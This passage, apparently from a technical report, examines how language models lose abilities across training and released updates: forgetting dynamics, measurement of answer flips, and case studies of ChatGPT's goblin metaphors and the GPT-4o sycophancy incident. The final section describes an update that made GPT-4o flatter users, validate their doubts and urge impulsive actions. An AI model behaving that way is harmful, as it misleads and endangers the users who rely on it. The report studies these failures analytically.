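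A version of the effect has also been proved for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Under gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make an answer less likely, an example changes the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. If an earlier removal has lowered $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5, the change is five times as large. The proof doesn't cover NPO, whose updates shrink as the model forgets the material.

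An ablation (a test with one component switched off) supports the overshooting explanation for language models. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method weakens the removal when the model has already half forgotten the material. After five batches, Phi-1.5 had a utility of 0.453 with the weakening and 0.335 without it. The version without it also erased more of the target text, as expected if it overshot.

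The damage also depends on how similar the batches are. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between removing BBC news articles and Harry Potter books, the first switch to an unrelated subject lowered utility only slightly. Removing the next batch of news articles did significant damage under the standard methods. A retention suite for a model that receives removal requests should therefore include material similar to what was just removed, even if nobody has asked to remove it.

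### Losing the ability to write before the ability to read

In the unlearning runs, each new batch targets particular knowledge, but an ability can also decay when training never targets it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated that decay from the more obvious effects of fine-tuning in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly which rules the model had learned.

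Every sequence in the grammar has 16 tokens, produced by expanding one symbol into a pair, then each member of the pair into another pair, and so on for four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol had six expansions, which worked as synonyms. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of each symbol's expansions and fine-tuned the model on the smaller grammar for up to ten million steps.

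The measure of production was how often the model's own sequences used a deleted expansion. In the comprehension test, the context contained deleted expansions, and the model had to predict a final token that the smaller grammar still allowed. Another test compared the model's internal state for a deleted expansion with its state for a permitted synonym.

The model soon went from producing deleted expansions in about half of all cases to producing them in nearly none. Its comprehension score stayed close to the best achievable, and it kept treating the deleted expansions as synonyms of the permitted ones. Both abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

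The model almost stopped producing deleted expansions early on, and anyone who looked at its output would have noticed. Its later loss of comprehension was silent. Production was already near zero and stayed there, while predictions on the new data kept improving or held steady, so neither measure could reveal the loss of comprehension. Even a comprehension test would have shown no change for most of the run, although the weights were already drifting.

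Luo and colleagues argue that the two losses have different causes, and they tested this by changing the learning rate $\eta$. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that makes each weight's step roughly the size of $\eta$, however large or small its gradient is. If the steps keep the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance $D$ is therefore

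$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should delay a loss tenfold if a steady push causes it, and a hundredfold if random movement does. Across three learning rates, the time before production declined was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time before comprehension declined was inversely proportional to its square. The new data consistently pushed the model away from producing deleted expansions, while random differences between training batches gradually reduced comprehension.

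By this reasoning, halving the learning rate doubles the time a model needs to learn something new but quadruples the time before comprehension fails. A developer could then teach a model about twice as much before its comprehension began to fail.

In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model's production of deleted expansions levelled off at a small value, but its internal representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression of the deleted expansions had therefore not caused the late loss.

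Weight decay made the late loss appear earlier. A decay of $\lambda$ moves the weights towards zero over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. When this was shorter than the time random drift took to damage the representations, they failed correspondingly earlier. The result fits Masip and colleagues' untested claim that decay makes unused features fade, but Luo and colleagues, who did not track individual features, attribute the harm to the movement of the weights as a whole.

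A weak pull towards the original weights had the opposite effect, delaying the late loss, and a strong enough pull kept the representations intact for the entire run. Neither the pull nor the decay changed how quickly the model stopped producing the deleted expansions, because stopping required only a small change to its weights.

The late loss also made recovery slower. Luo and colleagues took versions of the model from different points in one run and retrained them on the full grammar. Versions from between the two losses regained most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network learned them, as one would expect of spurious forgetting. Versions from after the late loss had largely lost that advantage. But relearning had already begun to slow before the representations failed, because the model had to undo increasingly strong suppression.

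They repeated the experiment with natural language. A model with 34 million weights was trained on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, and then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. After about 100 steps, or about 3.3 million tokens (a thousandth of the original training), it began to lose the ability to use French sentences as context for predicting English ones. Until about step 100, bilingual training restored the model's French almost immediately. From around step 1,000, the model needed almost as much retraining as one that had never seen French.

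Training on French alone gave a similar result, as did training on English and Turkish, whose grammars are very different. But the bilingual tests used a single random seed for fine-tuning, and the delay was far shorter than with the artificial grammar. When Luo and colleagues trained open coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use one formatting style, the two losses separated only "in limited cases". It remains uncertain whether a large commercial model would show such a delay, or how long it would last.

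### Random drift under evolution strategies

Random movement is a much larger part of training with evolution strategies, a way to fine-tune a model without gradients. At each step, the developer makes copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. When the model has billions of weights and there are only a few dozen copies, nearly all of each step is noise.

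The expected drift follows from a short calculation. In a model with $d$ weights, a random change has a squared length of about $d$ in suitable units. Averaging $N$ independent changes reduces this to about $d/N$. After $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the squared distance from the starting weights is

$$\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that Hoy and colleagues (2026) found that the drift of real language models matches this prediction to within a few percent. The paper estimates that a model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in a useful one. This irrelevant movement can have surprisingly little effect on performance.

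Researchers disagree about how much harm weight drift does. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to fine-tune models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Performance on the one earlier task they tracked declined progressively, and the weights drifted 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that a forgetting result based on a small training set, one model and one held-out benchmark can't distinguish broad forgetting from overfitting to the training examples. It adds that nobody has established that distance in weight space generally predicts forgetting, let alone causes it.

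One way to test the random-walk explanation is to vary the population size. *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), a post about its own research by Cognizant, a company that develops evolution strategies, reports such a comparison. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by around five percentage points with a population of 30, but the loss nearly disappeared with 256. The effect did not vary noticeably with model family or size across the Qwen and Llama models tested, which had 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

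These figures roughly fit the theory of the previous section. Random steps have no consistent first-order effect on an old ability, so the damage should grow on average with the squared distance. Raising the population from 30 to 256 makes the squared distance 8.5 times smaller. If the loss in accuracy were proportional to the squared distance, a loss of five points would shrink to about 0.6. The relationship may not be exactly proportional, but the prediction is of the right order of magnitude.

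Cognizant also tried pulling the weights towards their original values, the same kind of intervention that protected comprehension in Luo and colleagues' grammar. This brought the average loss at population 30 close to zero and added only 1–2% to the running time. The weights still moved much further than under GRPO, so distance alone doesn't determine the harm. In some settings, GRPO caused at least as much forgetting as evolution strategies, so a method that moves the weights little can still damage earlier skills. Cognizant was assessing its own method, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

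Part of the loss was temporary. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by eight points during the first 300 steps of training on Countdown but had returned to about its original level by the end. A random walk doesn't account for an ability coming back, so it can't fully explain these changes. Researchers had already reported similar recoveries in other kinds of networks.

### Temporary drops when training changes

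De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step rather than only at the end of each task, as was usual. The classifiers used experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply as soon as a new task began and then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues named this drop the stability gap.

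In a benchmark that divides 100 kinds of image into 20 successive tasks, a classifier averaged 32.9% accuracy on the usual test at the end of training. De Lange and colleagues also recorded its lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training. These lows averaged 0.5% when they tested at every step and 3.6% when they tested at every thousandth, so the classifier had almost completely failed at each earlier task at some point. It only partly recovered. By the end of training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks was still 32.3 points lower, on average, than just after it had learned them.

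The gap also appeared with several other methods for preventing forgetting, and it was larger when successive tasks were less alike. The interference formula suggests why replay doesn't prevent the gap: stored examples of a task the model has just mastered produce almost no gradient, so they begin to counteract forgetting only after the first steps on the new task have done some damage.

In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested whether unlimited access to old data removes the stability gap. They trained small networks to balance a pole in three successive versions of the task, which differed only in how the network received its observations. After each switch, the network could still practise every earlier version, and training drew equally on all of them. Averaged over 50 runs per algorithm, performance on the earlier versions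 still dropped substantially after at least one switch under all four learning algorithms, then recovered partly or completely.

Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the weights before and after a switch. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first version stayed high all along this line, although it dropped markedly during training. Ordinary training therefore did not follow an available path to the new weights that would have kept performance high.

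Momentum may explain part of the detour. Many optimisers carry some of their previous movement into the next step, and *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) finds that they overshoot when the task changes. Clearing the stored movement at that point often reduced the gap. But Pusch and colleagues saw the drop whether or not they cleared the optimiser's memory, so momentum can't be the only cause.

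*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports a smaller drop after a switch when the influence of new examples rises gradually from zero. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly just after a switch. This improves retention at the end of training as well, and the paper concludes that instability at task boundaries is a major source of forgetting in its settings. If so, some of these drops leave permanent damage. But pulling the weights back also limits their total movement, which might explain the improvement instead.

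A drop that fully recovers during training does no harm if the developer releases only finished versions. It matters if the model keeps learning while people use it, or if the developer stops a run early and releases a version from the low point.

### Telling the patterns apart

When tests are far apart, a sudden drop in a table of scores can come from gradual loss, a true collapse or a temporary dip. Suppose a team tests its model after every 500 edits. A category that loses 0.04 points per edit drops 20 points between two tests. A category that loses 20 points in one bad edit gives the same result, and so may one tested during a temporary dip.

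If the team saved versions between the two tests, it can score them to see whether performance fell gradually or collapsed between two neighbouring versions. To recognise a temporary dip, it also needs to score versions from after the low point, because a dip looks like lasting damage until recovery begins.

After a true collapse, the team can apply the last update alone to the reference version to check whether that update is destructive by itself. ROME's disabling edits broke a fresh model, so leaving out the faulty edit would have prevented the collapse. The MEMIT edit that triggered the collapse at about 1,400 edits was not destructive by itself. Leaving it out would probably have delayed the failure by only a few edits, because the accumulated changes would have remained.

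## Comparisons of successive released models

Unlike most training experiments, comparisons of released versions study real updates, but an outsider sees only the model before and after. The evaluator gives both versions the same items and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It is harder to tell which changes mean that the model has lost an ability, because a lucky guess, a different answer format or random variation in training can also cause them.

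An early study by Xie and colleagues showed how much random variation there is in language models. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They then replaced it with several other models fine-tuned on the same data. On the four tasks they report in most detail, every replacement produced negative flips (answers that went from right to wrong) on at least 1.98% of the items. On a task that involved recognising duplicate questions, moving to the larger BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 points but produced negative flips on 2.82% of the items.

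Even retraining BERT-base with a different random seed turned between 2.32% and 4.17% of items from right to wrong, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues reported a similar result in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) for tasks such as parsing, where the output is a structure rather than a single label.

To see how widely negative flip rates vary, Xie and colleagues trained 20 old and 20 new copies of BERT-base to recognise paraphrases and compared them in pairs. The rate averaged 4.30%, with a spread of 1.53 points. When BERT-large replaced BERT-base, it averaged 5.37%, with a spread of 2.69 points. These ranges overlap so much that one could not tell from a single pair's flip rate whether the new model had a different architecture or only a different seed.

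A flip caused by the seed can still be part of a serious loss of skill. Xie and colleagues also wrote templates for ten narrow skills, such as recognising that a sentence keeps its meaning when a synonym replaces a word, and generated 500 test cases for each. BERT-base passed every synonym case, but BERT-large failed 42% of them with one seed and 77% on average over five seeds. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, and the tests they failed varied with the seed. On the ordinary paraphrase benchmark, the same kind of update produced only 5.88% negative flips. Training the new model to imitate the old one reduced these losses but did not eliminate them.

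### Correcting for lucky guesses

In the largest comparison of this kind for newer language models, Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a model and a version that a developer had made by training it further. The researchers divided 12 public benchmarks into almost 100 smaller tests and sorted these into nine groups. A later version of the study adds six sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers.

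Most of the items are multiple-choice, so a model can get one right by luck, get it wrong after an update and appear to have forgotten something it never knew. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Random picks are wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$. If the model's accuracy is $a$, its errors make up a share $1-a$ of the items, and the lucky guesses that go with those errors make up

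$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

An apparent loss due to chance requires a lucky guess before the update and an error after it. Treating those events as independent gives

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

They subtract this from the raw share of items that went from right to wrong and set any negative result to zero. The expected chance gains are equally large, so the correction doesn't change the difference between gains and losses unless a negative result is set to zero.

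Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answers become right. Raw forgetting is 10%. Before the update, lucky guesses made up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the items. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2%, the part of raw forgetting due to chance. Subtracting it leaves adjusted forgetting of 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example, and their formula gives 8%, but they report "about 6%" in both the first version of their paper and the one published at ICLR 2026.

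The formula also corrects for less guessing than the guessing assumption implies. It multiplies the lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate, as if those items were no harder than the rest. But if the model still doesn't know an item and guesses again among four options, it will be wrong three times out of four on average. If a model stays at 80% accuracy and its knowledge doesn't change, guessing alone makes 5% of all items go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3 percentage points of that, so the remaining 3.7 would look like forgetting.

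Real models probably do better than this because they tend to repeat their guesses. Harmon and colleagues included INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that they suspect had barely changed from its starting point. It lost 1.3% of the items and gained 1.4%. If they are right, random flips that survive the correction are rare in a strong model of that size. A weaker model guesses more often, so its error could be larger.

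### Where released models lose and gain

The table shows some of the results from the first version of the study. Each figure is the corrected share of all items in the group.

| Further training | Resulting model | Lost, all groups | Gained, all groups | Lost, culture | Lost, knowledge | Gained, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
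| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% | 17.8% | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% | 16.5% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Reasoning | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 11.7% | 35.0% |
| Reasoning, few examples | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
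| Reasoning, many examples | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% | 16.4% | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| Mathematics, many examples | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% | 49.9% | 33.8% | 6.9% |

Losses were heaviest in the culture and knowledge groups. Instruction tuning brought large gains in mathematics. Training on worked reasoning also improved logic, with R1-Distill-Llama gaining 28.9% of the logic items. Training on code or mathematics text improved other subjects little. Larger models generally lost less. When developers tuned the Qwen coding models to follow instructions, the model with 3 billion weights lost 13.0% and the one with 32 billion lost 8.4%.

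The group names are broader than the tests behind them. Culture includes only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, while knowledge includes counting objects and reading comprehension. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests by their similar patterns of loss and gain, which makes the differences between groups look cleaner than they might with groups chosen in advance. A large loss in "culture" is therefore only weak evidence about a model's knowledge of culture in general, although it is good evidence about the two tasks tested.

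Harmon and colleagues call a loss of 10% to 20% of the items moderate, a smaller loss low and a larger one high. By this scale, most of the released models showed low to moderate forgetting. By contrast, they classify seven of the ten earlier continual-learning studies they list as finding high forgetting. One of them, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* (2025), also found that forgetting increased with model size in models of 1 to 7 billion weights.

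Part of the gap may come from the training data. Laboratory studies often train a model on one narrow task after another, while developers tend to mix many kinds of data. Among the models trained on many reasoning examples, the OpenThinker series used a broad mixture and mostly showed low or moderate forgetting, while models trained on code alone forgot more. But no single factor explained the results for those models. Released models are also a favourable sample, since developers can discard training runs that damage a model too badly.

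The description "low to moderate" is less reassuring for someone who relies on the old version. Harmon and colleagues estimate that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could answer 54.5% of the items without guessing. A loss of 10.8% of all items is therefore about a fifth of the items it could answer, and the share is nearly a third for culture items.

Some of these losses and gains come from how the models answered. Base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, saw worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned models were told how to format their answers. On MMLU, the first version of the study also let only the tuned models reason before answering, which probably explains some of their gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain from reasoning training to better instruction following.

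Format also explains some of the losses. When Harmon and colleagues tested the coding models without worked examples, forgetting looked large because the models wrote code around their answers and the scoring program could not find them. Much of the loss disappeared with worked examples, so that part was spurious forgetting. Other code-trained models answered with a number when the instructions asked for the letter beside it. OpenMath2 gained 6.9% of the mathematics items but lost 17.1%. Because it was trained on mathematics, it is more likely to have stopped following the answer format than to have forgotten that much mathematics. The models may still have the old knowledge in such cases, but a program that expects a letter will break.

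### How much of the flipping is noise

If each version answers an item only once, a flip may reflect only the randomness in language models' output. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, addresses this with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's questionnaire score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli applies the index to test items, using repeated answers in place of repeated measurements.

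The test set had 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every item ten times. Let $p$ be the share of those ten answers that are right. Cacioli estimates the reliability $r$ of these scores by splitting the ten runs at random into two halves and measuring how closely the halves agree. The index for an item is then

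$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}, \qquad \text{SEM} = \text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $\text{SD}(p)$ is the standard deviation of $p$ over all items. The denominator is the standard error of the difference. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution of that width, an unchanged item will fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so Cacioli counts anything outside that range as a reliable change.

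Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The paper also reports the results without the items that both versions always got right or always got wrong.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliable gains, all 2,000 items | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliable losses, all 2,000 items | 10.3% | 12.7% |
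| Items left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Reliable gains among these | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliable losses among these | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The Llama figures are inconsistent. The excluded items cannot have changed, so excluding them should not alter the number of reliable changes. For Qwen, the count is 560 with or without them, but for Llama it is 426 among all 2,000 items and 591 among the remaining 952. With either count, many more items changed, in both directions, than the modest gains in overall accuracy suggest.

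But calling a change "reliable" overstates the evidence for an individual item. With ten runs, $p$ moves in steps of 0.1, and a difference of two correct answers passes the threshold in both comparisons. If both versions have exactly a 50% chance of getting an item right, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time, and the method will flag the item even though it hasn't changed. The standard error is too small for such items because it is averaged over the whole test, including many items that are always right or always wrong and so show no variation.

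Cacioli acknowledges that using one standard error for all items is a simplification. A check that estimated the error separately by difficulty classified even more changes as reliable, which Cacioli takes as a sign that the main analysis is cautious. For items near 50%, however, the binomial calculation suggests that the analysis is not cautious enough. More repetitions would reduce the error. With Xu and Wu's 50 runs per item, the standard error of the difference for such an item is 10 percentage points, so their minimum drop of 20 points is about two standard errors.

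Sampling noise can't explain the largest shifts. If two models each had a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, their scores out of ten would differ by five or more only about 4% of the time. Among the items that Cacioli counts as reliably changed, the median shift was five answers for Llama and nine for Qwen. Most of Qwen's changes must therefore reflect real differences between the two Qwen models.

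Cacioli also compared the counts with what chance would produce, by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. Qwen's 254 losses did not exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, which was 299. Swapping an item's labels turns a gain into a loss, or a loss into a gain, but leaves the total number of changes the same. With 560 changed items, random swaps would produce about 280 losses on average and more than 299 only about 5% of the time, which matches the reported percentile. The check therefore seems to test whether gains outnumber losses or the reverse, so Qwen's result doesn't mean that the losses were noise.

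The corresponding percentile for Llama, 229, is consistent with a total of 426 changes. That total consists of about 220 gains and 206 losses, neither of which exceeds 229. Cacioli reports that both gains and losses exceed the percentile, but uses the larger counts of 321 and 270.

Repeating a question also doesn't measure variation from training. Two models that differ only in their random seed can disagree with each other even when each gives a consistent answer across ten tries. To measure how many flips ordinary retraining causes, a developer has to train another copy, which is expensive for a large model. Xie and colleagues did this with BERT.

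Cacioli's breakdown by subject is more relevant to silent regressions than the total number of changed items. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both improved overall, but Llama 3.1 had about three reliable losses for every two gains in physics, and Qwen3 had five for every four in law. The mix of gains and losses varied between subjects more than chance would explain, although the association between subject and outcome was weak (0.118 for Llama and 0.148 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1). That test did not separately establish the decline in physics or law.

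The results also show a problem with building a suite only from items the old version handled well. Among the 187 remaining items that Llama 3 got right at least 80% of the time, 105 showed a reliable loss and none a reliable gain. Among the 454 it got right at most 20% of the time, 163 showed a reliable gain and none a reliable loss. Scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and some are there partly by luck. A suite of the old version's successes will therefore tend to show losses even when the new version is equally good.

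Cacioli also tested the Llama models once on each item with sampling switched off, so that they always chose the most probable next token, and the results differed from those of the ten runs. Of the 329 items that flipped in the single run, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs, and 179 of the 425 items with a reliable change did not flip. The figure of 179 probably overstates what a single run misses, since some of those "reliable" changes will be noise.

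### A false cliff in GPT-4

A poorly balanced test can make a shift in a model's habits look like a lost ability. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported that the model's ability to identify prime numbers had fallen sharply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test contained only primes, so a model could do well by answering "prime" by default. In their view, the update had changed GPT-4's default answer without changing its mathematical ability.

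Suppose a model knows nothing about primes and answers "prime" to 95% of all numbers. After an update, it answers "prime" to only 5% of them. On a test that contains only primes, its accuracy drops from 95% to 5%, although it has lost no ability. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, it scores 50% both times.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test. In the revised results, which Cacioli cites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. On an evenly balanced test, a fixed answer or random guessing would score about 50%, which is close to the June score but far below the March score. The revised results therefore show a large loss of accuracy that a changed default can't fully explain. They don't show whether the June version had lost the ability or had only stopped working through the problem before answering.

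To avoid mistaking a change in the model's default answer for a loss of ability, a developer can include items with each possible correct answer and score them separately. In a test that asks whether numbers are prime, if accuracy falls on primes and rises on composites, the default answer has probably changed. If it falls on both, the loss is more likely to be genuine.

### Finding the update that caused a loss

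Even when a loss between two releases is genuine, the comparison does not show which update batch caused it, and there may have been many. Testing intermediate releases can narrow the search. Harmon and colleagues tested three successive stages of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, the model after further training on code, and that coding model after instruction tuning. The table gives their estimates of the share of items the model answered correctly at each stage, excluding lucky guesses.

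| Stage | Culture | Mathematics | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% |
| After training on code | 60.8% | 40.8% | 57.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 37.8% | 61.2% | 54.9% |

Most of the loss in culture came with instruction tuning, when the average over all groups fell by only 2.7 points. Comparing only the first and last models would have shown the same total loss but not the stage at which it happened. The table shows a 23-point drop in culture at that stage, but its correction for guessing magnifies changes on questions with few options. Raw accuracy fell by about 15 points. The researchers also changed the prompts between the base models and the instruction-tuned one, which may account for part of the drop.

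These results do not show whether the loss built up gradually during instruction tuning or came from one bad batch. A developer who saved checkpoints during the tuning could test them to find out, but a customer who has only the two released versions can tell only that the loss happened between them.

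## Case reports from deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published explanations of why an update went wrong, drawing on internal records such as training data and lists of changes. Three of these accounts are detailed enough to trace a fault from the change that caused it to its repair.

### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly compared things to goblins and gremlins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes one phrase a user reported, "because ovens are filthy little goblins". No falling test score or odd training metric pointed to a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to a single reward used in training.

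ChatGPT had a feature that let users choose a personality, such as "Nerdy". OpenAI trained its models for this feature with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to encourage a playful style and did not realise that it gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

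OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither word seemed common enough to be alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause for several more months.

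After the launch of GPT-5.4 in early 2026, employees and users noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins. The overall count was enough to detect a change but not to locate it. This time OpenAI divided the answers by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its average response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

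OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to favour answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets examined, compared with about half expected if the words did not affect the reward. This explained the habit in Nerdy conversations but not in others. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other contexts. Ren and colleagues had seen something similar in small models, where changing the labels in the training prompts only partly protected answers in the original format.

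The evidence for this spread is indirect, because a second reward that favoured creatures in every context could also have made both rates rise together. OpenAI could rule that out by training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and comparing them, but it reports no such experiment.

The habit could also outlast the reward, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning. As goblins became more common in those answers, they also became more common in the examples, and training on them could make the next model use the word more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the increase came from this reuse.

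In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward from training, and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt to avoid the subject. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published its explanation the day after *Wired* revealed this instruction. The explanation includes a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references back, so OpenAI evidently expected the habit to still be in the weights.

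This case is the closest of the three to the delayed damage in training experiments, because a fault from one round of training appeared in models from later rounds. But the fault was an unwanted habit, and OpenAI reports no loss of ability. The case also doesn't support the idea that hidden damage crosses a threshold, since the increase could already be seen by counting the words after the GPT-5.1 launch.

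### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much reliance on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company built and tested the update. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage (Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

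OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them in a single model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among others, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

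Testing each change separately could miss this. As an invented example, suppose training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. The separate tests would show no fault, so the developer also has to test the combined model for sycophancy.

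OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed this unease and released the update.

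A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users often like being agreed with, so a model that agreed too readily could raise the scores that OpenAI was watching. The loss may therefore have counted as a gain, unlike in the 2,000-item example at the start of this report, where gains in other categories hid the loss.

A *New York Times* investigation gives a harsher account. The *Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the update won the A/B tests because people who used it came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it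 anyway. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, testers had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to user metrics. If the *Times* is right that testers also identified sycophancy, OpenAI released the update after detecting the problem.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the model's sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But The Decoder reports that the previous version also had problems with sycophancy. If so, a test that compared the update only with that version would have understated how sycophantic the update was.

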